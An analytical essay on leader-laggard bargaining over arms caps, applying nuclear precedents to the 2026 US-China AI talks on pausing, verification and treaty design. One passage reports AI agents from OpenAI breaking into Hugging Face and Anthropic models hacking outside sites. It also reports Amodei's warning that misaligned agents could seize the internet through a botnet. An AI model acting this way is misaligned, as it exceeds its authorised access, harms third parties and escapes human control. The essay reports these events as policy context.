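| Multiple warheads, 1969–74 | United States | Both, on incompatible terms | United States, then the Soviet Union | Flight tests, but not warheads in silos | Soviet deployment, which led to an outline deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1981–87 | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | United States until 1983, then both | Bases by satellite, but spare missiles only with inspectors | American missiles to trade, and Gorbachev |
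| China's nuclear weapons, 2019–26 | United States and Russia | United States | China | Silos, but not warheads | Nothing yet |

Fear is the weakest of the four explanations. If fear determined when governments agreed to limits, a freeze should have been likely in 1964, only 15 months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1983 the talks broke down even though huge crowds were protesting against nuclear weapons in Western Europe. Fear may have led governments to negotiate, but it did not make the side that was behind accept a bad position.

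Cost explains 1922 better than anything else. It also contributed later, since the Vietnam War had left Americans reluctant to pay for a more expensive arms race and Gorbachev needed to spend less. But the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States throughout the 1960s and still paid for hundreds of new missiles before it would negotiate.

Verification affected what the countries limited more than when they limited it. SALT I covered launchers because satellites could count them, and left out warheads, which satellites could not see. In the five cases, no government stopped stalling because of a new verification method while its other interests stayed the same. American scientists set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986, but this did not end American nuclear testing. A lack of verification could still prevent a deal. The chance of a simple MIRV ban disappeared when testing finished,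 and the 1987 treaty would have been hard to approve without inspectors.

Of the four explanations, parity fits best. The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was behind in launchers and accepted one once it had caught up, then did the same with MIRVs. China's refusal also fits. Japan's case does not, because Japan accepted a 60% ratio with no prospect of reaching equality.

Each government's expectations about what would happen next explain all these decisions better than the gap alone. Japan settled because it would probably have fallen further behind, and the Soviet Union held out in 1964 because it could expect to catch up. The United States refused Brezhnev's freeze in 1981 because its own missiles were due in two years. Nixon refused to stop MIRV tests because he expected the American lead to last. These decisions fit the earlier worked example, in which the direction of the gap matters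 more than its size. But the leading side can misjudge that direction, as the United States did with MIRVs. It gave up its best chance of a ban in 1969 for an advantage that had begun to disappear by 1974.

### What five cases cannot show

The table leaves out talks that never began because nobody could verify compliance, so, like most records of past negotiations, it probably understates how much verification matters. The five cases are also not fully independent, because the launcher and MIRV talks were parts of the same negotiation and the United States took part in every case.

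"Parity" is also a flexible explanation, because anyone looking back can choose a measure on which the sides were roughly equal. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 50 percent more land-based missiles than the United States, while the United States had over 50 percent more warheads. A stricter test would fix the measure in advance and check whether deals were more common at times of parity than at other times, counting the years of parity that produced no deal.

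The result also seems to contradict the race models, in which near-equal countries have the strongest reason to race. The value of winning probably explains the difference. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, and Kissinger told senators that more power no longer necessarily brought more "usable political strength". A small lead was worth little, so both sides could accept stopping at parity. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.1 makes a mutual pause stable at parity even if neither country fears catastrophe. If governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, they could find parity in AI much harder to accept than parity in missiles.

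Another difference is that AI changes faster than missiles did. The Soviet Union could spend four years building before it was ready to talk, because the missiles it was trying to match changed little. The American lead in AI models is only a few months, so a laggard could close it, or fall much further behind, between two rounds of talks. Stalling on missiles was also safer than stalling on AI may be, because missile programs posed little danger to their owners until someone used the missiles.

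Outsiders can check less in AI now than they could with MIRVs in 1970, when that technology was at the same stage. Data centers have civilian uses, unlike missile silos, and training runs happen indoors, whereas foreign radar could track MIRV test flights. Leicht argues that progress on AI verification has made checks technically possible but not acceptable to governments that increasingly guard their models as strategic assets.

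Diffusion also sets AI apart from missiles. An AI laggard advances partly by learning from the leader, while the Soviet Union had to design and test its own MIRVs. The laggard may therefore find it harder than the Soviet Union did to reach parity once the leader stops, which gives it a reason to stall while the leader is still advancing.

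## What did Washington and Beijing do in 2026?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither government seems to have offered the other a cap, with or without inspections. The loudest calls to slow down came from the heads of American AI companies. Officials in Washington rejected them because China might catch up. Commentators in Beijing also rejected them, because a slowdown might leave China behind.

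### The May summit

The two governments had little to build on. In 2024 the United States sent security officials and technical experts to Geneva to discuss AI with China. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), China sent political officials, who refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

Some Chinese experts sounded much keener on AI restraint in April 2026. Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at an event in the US Capitol and called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes that the company would not release it to the public. Chinese state media were skeptical at first but later acknowledged its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

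President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the American side in the AI talks, said the American lead had made such talks possible. The lead can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when China refused to discuss safety. Mythos demonstrated both the American lead and the danger, so it is hard to tell which made Beijing more willing to talk. Bessent had told the Wall Street Journal in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", so he was unlikely to accept a cap that gave up any of the lead.

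*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, concluded instead that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, China was stalling over trade, but the delay would also benefit its AI companies, which could keep buying the chips and machinery that existing rules allowed.

### A summer of incidents

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked outside sites. Both companies paused training of new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier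 of automated AI development", but they did not say how.

Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and the United States and China face the same problem.

The Trump administration was already holding back some American models. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounted to licensing. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt. Restraining American companies but not their Chinese rivals suggests that the administration cared about more than keeping its lead. But the measures delayed only releases, so the labs could continue their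 research in private.

Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for the next talks. It had two main demands:

- **Threats, not competition.** The two countries should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition".
- **Rules for American companies too.** Before asking China to restrict its models, Washington should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits.

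The Chinese side had also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This resembles a ban above a capability threshold, and it may be the closest either country came to proposing a cap all year. But it was only an idea, and it didn't set a threshold or provide for inspectors.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets most of the second demand, since several states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits. That seems generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028 and the federal licensing rules remain secret.

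Washington's proposal was much weaker. Reuters reported that American officials had suggested asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On September 8, Bessent ruled out anything stronger, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reported his remarks.

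### Amodei asks for a slowdown and tighter chip controls

Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

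His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
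3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wrote that companies would go on training models, so his plan is closest to a limit on the rate of progress, not a freeze. He also wanted to preserve "the United States' lead in AI". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centers. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 similarly urges democracies not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

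The simple formula from Gan's model shows how the leader could slow down and stay ahead. Suppose the leader is six units ahead and both countries advance by one unit a month, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets 0.8 of its unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. The leader then slows down by 40%.

| What else changes | Gap after a year (units) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 |
| The laggard's own research also slows by 40% | 4.1 |
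| The laggard's own research and the rate of diffusion both slow by 40% | 6.0 |
| The rate of diffusion halves, and the laggard's own research continues as before | 6.0 |

Even if both countries slow their research equally, the lead shrinks, because the country behind still learns from what the leader has already discovered. To slow down without losing ground, the leader therefore has to reduce this diffusion. If it could halve diffusion, it could slow down by 40% and keep its whole lead without China's agreement.

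The numbers are only illustrative, and halving diffusion would be hard when smugglers bring so many chips into China. But they show how Amodei's chip controls and distillation measures were connected to the rest of his plan. They also show why Beijing would dislike the plan, since China would face tighter controls whether or not it joined the slowdown, and the only benefit Amodei offered it in return was a safer world.

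### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported on September 14. That day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Neither ministry seems to have responded to Amodei's idea of a verified agreement. Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy.

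Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, argued in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the leading AI companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. The newspaper noted that Anthropic was still signing very large computing contracts, that its plans for a record stock offering had become public the day before the essay appeared, and that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the companies of seeking regulation that would protect them.

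*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that when you are ahead and struggling to stay there, "you want everyone else to slow down". This matches the earlier worked example, in which a leader that is losing ground wants an early cap.

The Chinese critics are partly right, since Amodei said he wanted to keep the American lead. But his fear of a catastrophe could still be sincere. He wrote that AI was accelerating its own development, and if that were happening fastest in American labs, a company that cared only about its lead would have good reason to keep going. Anthropic's failure to slow down is also weak evidence that he was insincere, because he argued that companies need to slow down together.

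Qi's experts go further and say that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are trying to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge. If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American policy could be evidence against the theory. Global Times is also a state-run newspaper, so its choice of experts probably reflects the official line more than what Chinese strategists think in private.

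### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

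The two governments published their accounts of the summit on September 25 and 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces what each wrote about AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
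| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for emergencies | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Cap, slowdown or inspections | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the talks the White House announced were not specifically about superhuman systems. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use it in its own account.

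Berkowitz notes that the agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

Before the talks, the Center for American Progress suggested five results. The governments delivered the first, an emergency channel. They also set a date for another meeting but did not say it would cover the pace of AI development. They did not announce a shared definition of a genuine security threat or a joint commitment to publish safety research, and the AI passages in their statements did not mention any shared concern about losing control of AI.

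Even so, the agreement went further than the talks in Geneva. China had been willing to discuss AI risks while American chip controls were still in force, so it had at least relaxed its 2024 condition. On September 28 it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). However, a channel for incidents does not slow either side's progress, so China's acceptance of one is weak evidence about whether it would accept a cap.

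### From Shenzhen to Hong Kong

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep humans in charge of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He warned that the United States should have no illusions about its differences with China. According to the same report, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

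Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the surrounding business summit, told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

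It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had said it would. The presidents' meeting is not evidence that it did, because the dialogue was supposed to be a separate exchange between officials. If the dialogue did not meet, that would be the first missed deadline of the process, but it would not be enough to show which side, if either, was stalling.

The dispute over chips probably matters more. Chip restrictions slow the laggard's research, so they make waiting more attractive to a leader that hopes to pull away. They also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wants anything except a larger lead. But a government that plans to trade its restrictions for a cap needs to have some in place first. Nothing either government published about AI in September suggests such a trade.

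On December 2, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said China should not hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another", and wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy. His remarks come from a South China Morning Post account relayed by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026) likewise reports that Chinese researchers preferred targeted safeguards to a general slowdown.

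Gao's position differs greatly from what Xue and Yi said in Washington in April. In between, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which brought China close to the American frontier on some measures, and Amodei tied a slowdown to tighter chip controls. A country that is behind should become less interested in slowing down if it believes it is catching up or expects to be the only one slowed. But Gao, Xue and Yi may have disagreed all along, and none of them sets policy.

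### Does the laggard want talks in order to slow the leader?

Not everyone expects a laggard to avoid talks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind. Their argument has three steps:

1. China trails in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.
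2. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would see to it that Chinese companies did not.
3. Inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count.

They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They recommend that the United States go as fast as possible while denying China chips, software and talent.

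The first two steps are sound as a matter of bargaining. In the calculation above, a leader that slowed by 40% lost two-fifths of its lead in a year if the laggard kept its pace. The argument also explains some of what China has done. It has campaigned for a global AI organization and wants the West to share its technology with poorer countries, which would increase diffusion. The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of "pausing" AI development.

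The third step is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own policy depends on controlling who gets it. They could fairly reply that controlling sales by a few chipmakers is easier than inspecting thousands of chips inside China. But having so few chipmakers would also help inspectors estimate how many chips each country had. Their example of the legal brief shows that a ban on particular uses would be hard to check, but not that a limit on giant data centers would be.

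Their theory also fits poorly with what China did in the autumn of 2026. If China wanted to slow the leader down and then cheat, it should have welcomed a campaign by American companies to slow themselves. It could have praised Amodei's essay, opposed the chip controls and offered to discuss the rest. Instead, its ministries attacked him, and three months later a senior adviser rejected slowing down altogether.

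Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, has an explanation that fits this response better. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of any deal that might slow their country's progress or keep it in second place. China is similarly cautious about nuclear talks, where it has the smaller arsenal.

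Both accounts could be right about different kinds of cap. A country that is behind should like an equal ceiling, or any rule that binds its rival more than itself, and should dislike a freeze in place. When Chinese diplomats talk of pausing, they may have one of the first two in mind. When Chinese commentators hear an American executive talk of slowing down while keeping the lead, they reasonably assume a freeze. Telling the two accounts apart would require offering Beijing an equal ceiling with strict inspections. Dodge and Hochberg would expect it to reject the inspections, while the China Zhao describes might accept them if the ceiling were really equal.

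Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. That would explain why China called for coordination without giving much detail, though American officials did not offer much detail either.

### Did the leader seek a freeze while the laggard stalled?

Bargaining theory predicts that a leader whose lead is shrinking will want an early cap, and that the laggard will then stall. The US government did not seek a cap in 2026, so it behaved more like a leader that expects its lead to grow.

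Washington and the company heads may be split because they disagree about the danger of AI, even if they both expect the American lead over China to grow. In the earlier example, the side with a growing lead should wait if the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month and sign if it is 2%. Amodei's warning about what AI agents might do within a year implies that he would choose the higher figure. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he would choose the lower one, though he may not think of the problem in these terms.

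Bessent gave a different reason, that China would not pause. His logic is sound if he is right about China. In the version of Roussel and colleagues' model with two equal countries, a government should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause too. Otherwise it does better to race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. But Bessent was making a prediction about China, and nobody in Washington is known to have tested it by making an offer. The Nixon administration was equally sure that Moscow would refuse a simple ban on testing multiple warheads, and never proposed one either.

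The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent's objection, that China won't cooperate, may be sincere or an excuse. Chinese cooperation could change American policy only if the objection is sincere.

The company heads want a narrower pause than their critics suggest. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai accurately describes Anthropic's proposed pause as conditional, with leading labs in several countries stopping together under effective verification. No American company has offered to stop first. After the September summit, Amodei turned to domestic law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

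Whether China stalled is harder to judge, because a country can stall only if someone has offered it a deal. China accepted talks about risk and an incident channel, while its advisers spoke against slowing down. A country that is behind and wants time to catch up would behave this way, but so would one that sees no reason for a cap or is waiting for a serious proposal. The Soviet Union's stalling in 1964 was much clearer because it had turned down an actual offer.

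### Verification without an offer

People outside government supplied most of the ideas for verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argued that governments don't need to wait for new technology. It described "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read staff messages and work records.

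If that is right, verification was ready throughout 2026 and did nothing to bring a cap closer. The proposal doesn't depend on unfinished devices, and human inspectors would notice many things that a power meter can't detect. But it comes close to the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, because inspectors who read a company's messages would also learn its research secrets. An American government that accuses Chinese labs of copying American models is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read American labs' messages. If neither government would accept this kind of verification, it isn't ready for use in a deal.

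The Economist described three levels of cooperation in May: talking about risks, adopting common tests without sharing the results, and sharing results under a formal agreement, which would probably require intrusive inspections. By November the two governments had agreed to the first and were discussing something like the second, but neither had publicly proposed the third. No binding cap was close enough for either country to stall over or race against, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether having verification available shortens stalling or sets off a rush to build.

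If Amodei's outside evaluators can work inside Anthropic for a year without leaking its secrets, negotiators will know more about what an inspector can safely see. The evaluations would also partly meet China's demand that American companies accept outside audits first. The American seismic stations in Kazakhstan played a similar role in 1986.

Bessent now has to guess what Beijing wants, and the quickest way to find out would be to take up its idea of joint testing. Washington could name one dangerous capability, propose a limit on it for both countries, and say who would check compliance. China would then have to accept, bargain over the terms or explain its refusal.

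## Which terms would remove the reward for waiting?

In the earlier example, a laggard that is catching up would get 40 of 100 units by signing today, while waiting a year is worth 44.3. Negotiators can remove the reward for waiting by giving the laggard more today or ensuring it gets less later. The table shows both options, assuming a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe.

| Terms | Leader: sign now or wait | Laggard: sign now or wait |
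|---|---|---|
| The split follows position (60–40 now, 50–50 in a year) | 60 or 44.3 | 40 or 44.3 |
| The same, but the leader pays 5 units for a signature now | 55 or 44.3 | 45 or 44.3 |
| 50–50 whenever they sign | 50 or 44.3 | 50 or 44.3 |
| 60–40 whenever they sign | 60 or 53.2 | 40 or 35.5 |
| Outside pressure holds the laggard to 45 next year | 60 or 48.8 | 40 or 39.9 |
| Outside pressure pushes the laggard down to 30 next year | 60 or 62.0 | 40 or 26.6 |

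In every row except the first and the last, both countries prefer to sign now.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

A laggard may not believe a promise of money in instalments. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests offering knowledge instead. Its precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

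In the model, two states make discoveries one at a time. Any discovery could turn out to be the transformative AI that ends the race, but nobody knows which one. Research is expensive, and new technology sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

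The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, and it avoids the accidents the laggard would have caused. In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 per period to each state if they share it, so the leader gives up 0.45 per period for each discovery it shares. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Because the laggard's knowledge keeps growing, it could always rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

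Paying the laggard not to race can fail because the leader's advantage grows while the laggard holds back. Eventually the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the payments end, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, until neither side wants to begin the deal. However, Stafford and Trager find some cases where only cash works.

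A deal also depends on the size of the gap. In the main example, the winner of the race gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. A deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". If the loser loses only 1, no gap works, because the leader doesn't fear a race enough to compensate the laggard. The effect also appears only when ordinary discoveries have a middling value. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without compensation, and if they are very valuable, both states race at any distance.

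In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can't choose when to bargain, but their result implies that it can benefit from waiting. A laggard three discoveries behind will get no offer until it has closed the gap to two. It then does better by signing than by continuing to race. Poor verification need not prevent the deal, since some versions hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

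The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this fairly well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries that could have built their own bombs wanted something in return, and the final text of June 1968 guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. But some studies find that countries that received help with this technology were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

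AI has a worse version of this problem, because the leader's older methods are what a laggard needs to catch up. If the American government shared them while trying to stop distillation, it would be giving away what it wants to protect. The leader could share the use of its models instead. In *Part III* of a study of security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how a laggard could run the leader's model privately on its own protected chips. The laggard could not copy the model, and the leader could not take it back. That would make sharing one model safe, but the laggard would learn too little from it to threaten a race if the leader withheld the next one.

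### An equal ceiling with room to grow

If both countries will face the same ceiling whenever they sign, the laggard gains nothing by catching up first. If the ceiling is also above both countries' present level, the leader doesn't have to scrap anything. Going by the 2025 training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would let the United States double the size of its largest run and let China increase its own 67-fold.

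The leader pays for this once it reaches the ceiling. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for when a country would accept an even deal rather than race. It accepts if

W × (1 − p) × P < 1,

where W is the value of winning compared with the deal, p is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and P is the country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. They consider 1.5 a reasonable upper limit for W and 10% a reasonable lower limit for p. At those limits, a country signs if its chance of winning is below 74%. They suggest that a leader with an 80% chance might still join. At those limits it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

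A country that is falling behind has good reason to press for equality early. Aarne and Petrie expect leading countries to prefer a weaker deal, in which they keep advancing but promise not to build anything that threatens other countries' security. A laggard that accepted this could be hopelessly outmatched by the time some unforeseen weapon appeared, so it would do better to use its military and economic leverage while it still has some.

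An equal ceiling on training runs would also favor the country with more chips, because it could run more copies of its AI as researchers and improve its methods faster. With about seven times as many chips as China, the United States might keep much of its lead, which would make the ceiling easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

The more basic difficulty with a high ceiling is that the race continues until someone reaches it.

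### A baseline dated before the talks

Negotiators could base a freeze in place on what each country had before the talks began. In the earlier example of a six-month rush, a laggard that rushed alone took four units from the leader and raised its payoff from 37.7 to 39.0. If the freeze were based on what each country had before the talks, the laggard would take nothing, and the extra danger from its rush would cut its payoff to 35.4.

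Keeping the date fixed however long the talks last also discourages stalling. The terms are then 60–40 whenever the countries sign, as in the fourth row of the first table, and the laggard loses 4.5 units by waiting a year.

The burden falls on whichever country has grown faster since the chosen date. That is probably the United States if the limit is on chips, but it could be either country if the limit is on what models can do.

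It is difficult to prove what a country had in the past. Chipmakers' sales records would show legal purchases, but smugglers have good reason not to keep records, so China could claim that chips bought last month had arrived a year ago. Knowledge is even harder to give up. A country could delete a model it trained after the cutoff date, but its engineers would remember how to build another.

The leader also has to be able to hold to the baseline date in the talks, because a laggard that expects it to give way will keep building. If Washington had insisted in 1972 on the missile numbers of 1964, Moscow would have had to scrap hundreds of new missiles, and it had little reason to do so once it had caught up. So a laggard would believe a baseline a few months old, but probably not one several years old.

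### Caps that wait for a trigger

Governments could sign a cap now that takes effect only after an agreed event, such as an AI system passing a test of dangerous abilities. The side that is behind would lose little by signing, because it could keep catching up until then. Neither side would know who would be ahead when the cap took effect, which might make equal terms easier to accept. If inspectors installed their equipment beforehand, they could check the cap from its first day, leaving either side less time to rush ahead.

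In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend a looser arrangement. They doubt that either government will accept an enforceable deal under present conditions. Washington sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models. A crisis might briefly change both positions, so they want diplomats to have an "off-the-shelf" treaty ready.

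Governments would settle the scope, main duties and enforcement methods of a draft agreement in advance, and leave some parts open to fit the crisis. They would also agree on red lines, and each would give itself emergency powers that took effect automatically under defined conditions. The paper's precedent is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. That plan was drafted years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

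A drafted treaty is weaker than a signed one with a trigger, because either government can still refuse to sign when the crisis comes, but it is much easier to get. With either treaty, both governments would pay for preparations they might not use for years, and whichever was ahead when the cap took effect would give up the most.

Wilkinson and colleagues admit that a crisis may not bring governments together. Covid-19 harmed every country, yet governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it is easy to understand and hurts all the major powers equally. The attack on Hugging Face four months later did not hurt them equally. American AI agents carried it out, and China's state broadcaster later published a post asking Washington to investigate its own companies.

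The two governments would also have to agree that the trigger had been reached. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while judging whether AI has become dangerous would fall to experts who often disagree. A country close to the threshold would have a reason to hide its test results. Outsiders could observe a simpler trigger, such as a total number of chips, but it would be a poorer measure of danger and, as with any trigger, the race would continue until it was reached.

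### Short terms and matched safety research

A laggard risks less by signing a one-year freeze than a longer one. If it dislikes the result, it can start catching up again from roughly where it stopped, having lost a year of progress but also avoided a year of danger.

A promise to review the terms adds little to a freeze in place, because after a year the laggard will be about as far behind as before. If both sides have the same ceiling instead, the laggard could catch up by the review. Review dates therefore work better with a cap that lets the laggard improve its position.

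The result also depends on what happens if the review fails. Aarne and Petrie consider chips whose built-in rules expire unless the governments approve new ones. If the chips stop working when the rules expire, a government that has secretly found a way around the rules can refuse to approve new ones and leave its rival's chips disabled. If any single government can extend the old rules, it can agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones. Requiring several governments to approve an extension helps, but with only two countries, each has a veto again.

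An agreement could also require both countries to do equal amounts of safety research during each term. Neither could then leave the work to the other, and in Gan's model this helps a freeze last longer. The requirement would burden both countries, but more heavily a laggard with fewer chips and researchers.

A term short enough to sign easily could end before safety research produced results, and every renewal would give both countries another reason to rush. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a joint freeze brings most of its benefit in the second year. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, said that a few months would probably not be enough to make advanced AI reliably share human values, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research.

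A long term doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026.

### Limits built into the chips

Most of these terms rely on promises, and hardware could make some promises harder to break. Aarne and Petrie study "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would use a security processor sealed with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report how someone was using the chip, or it could block uses that break the rules, such as a training run above a certain size whose model hasn't passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require signatures from all or most member governments, so no government could quickly withdraw on its own.

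If the deal required only reports, both countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. They could immediately switch those chips to forbidden training if the deal broke down. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race.

They still think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable. If one country cheats and the other finds out, the other can respond at once, so cheating first gains little. With built-in limits, a country that secretly defeats them can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. Suppose the first to cheat has a 60% chance of winning under reports alone and a 90% chance under built-in limits. If winning is worth W = 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worth 0.8 under reports and 1.2 under built-in limits, compared with 1 for keeping the deal.

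Limits built into chips would appeal to a country deciding whether to sign now mainly because they last. The country that is behind could get a say over future rules, and the leader could not easily cancel that say after pulling further ahead. To guard against backdoors, each side could supply a security processor, and the chip would run only when both processors gave the same answer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, which both countries would pay.

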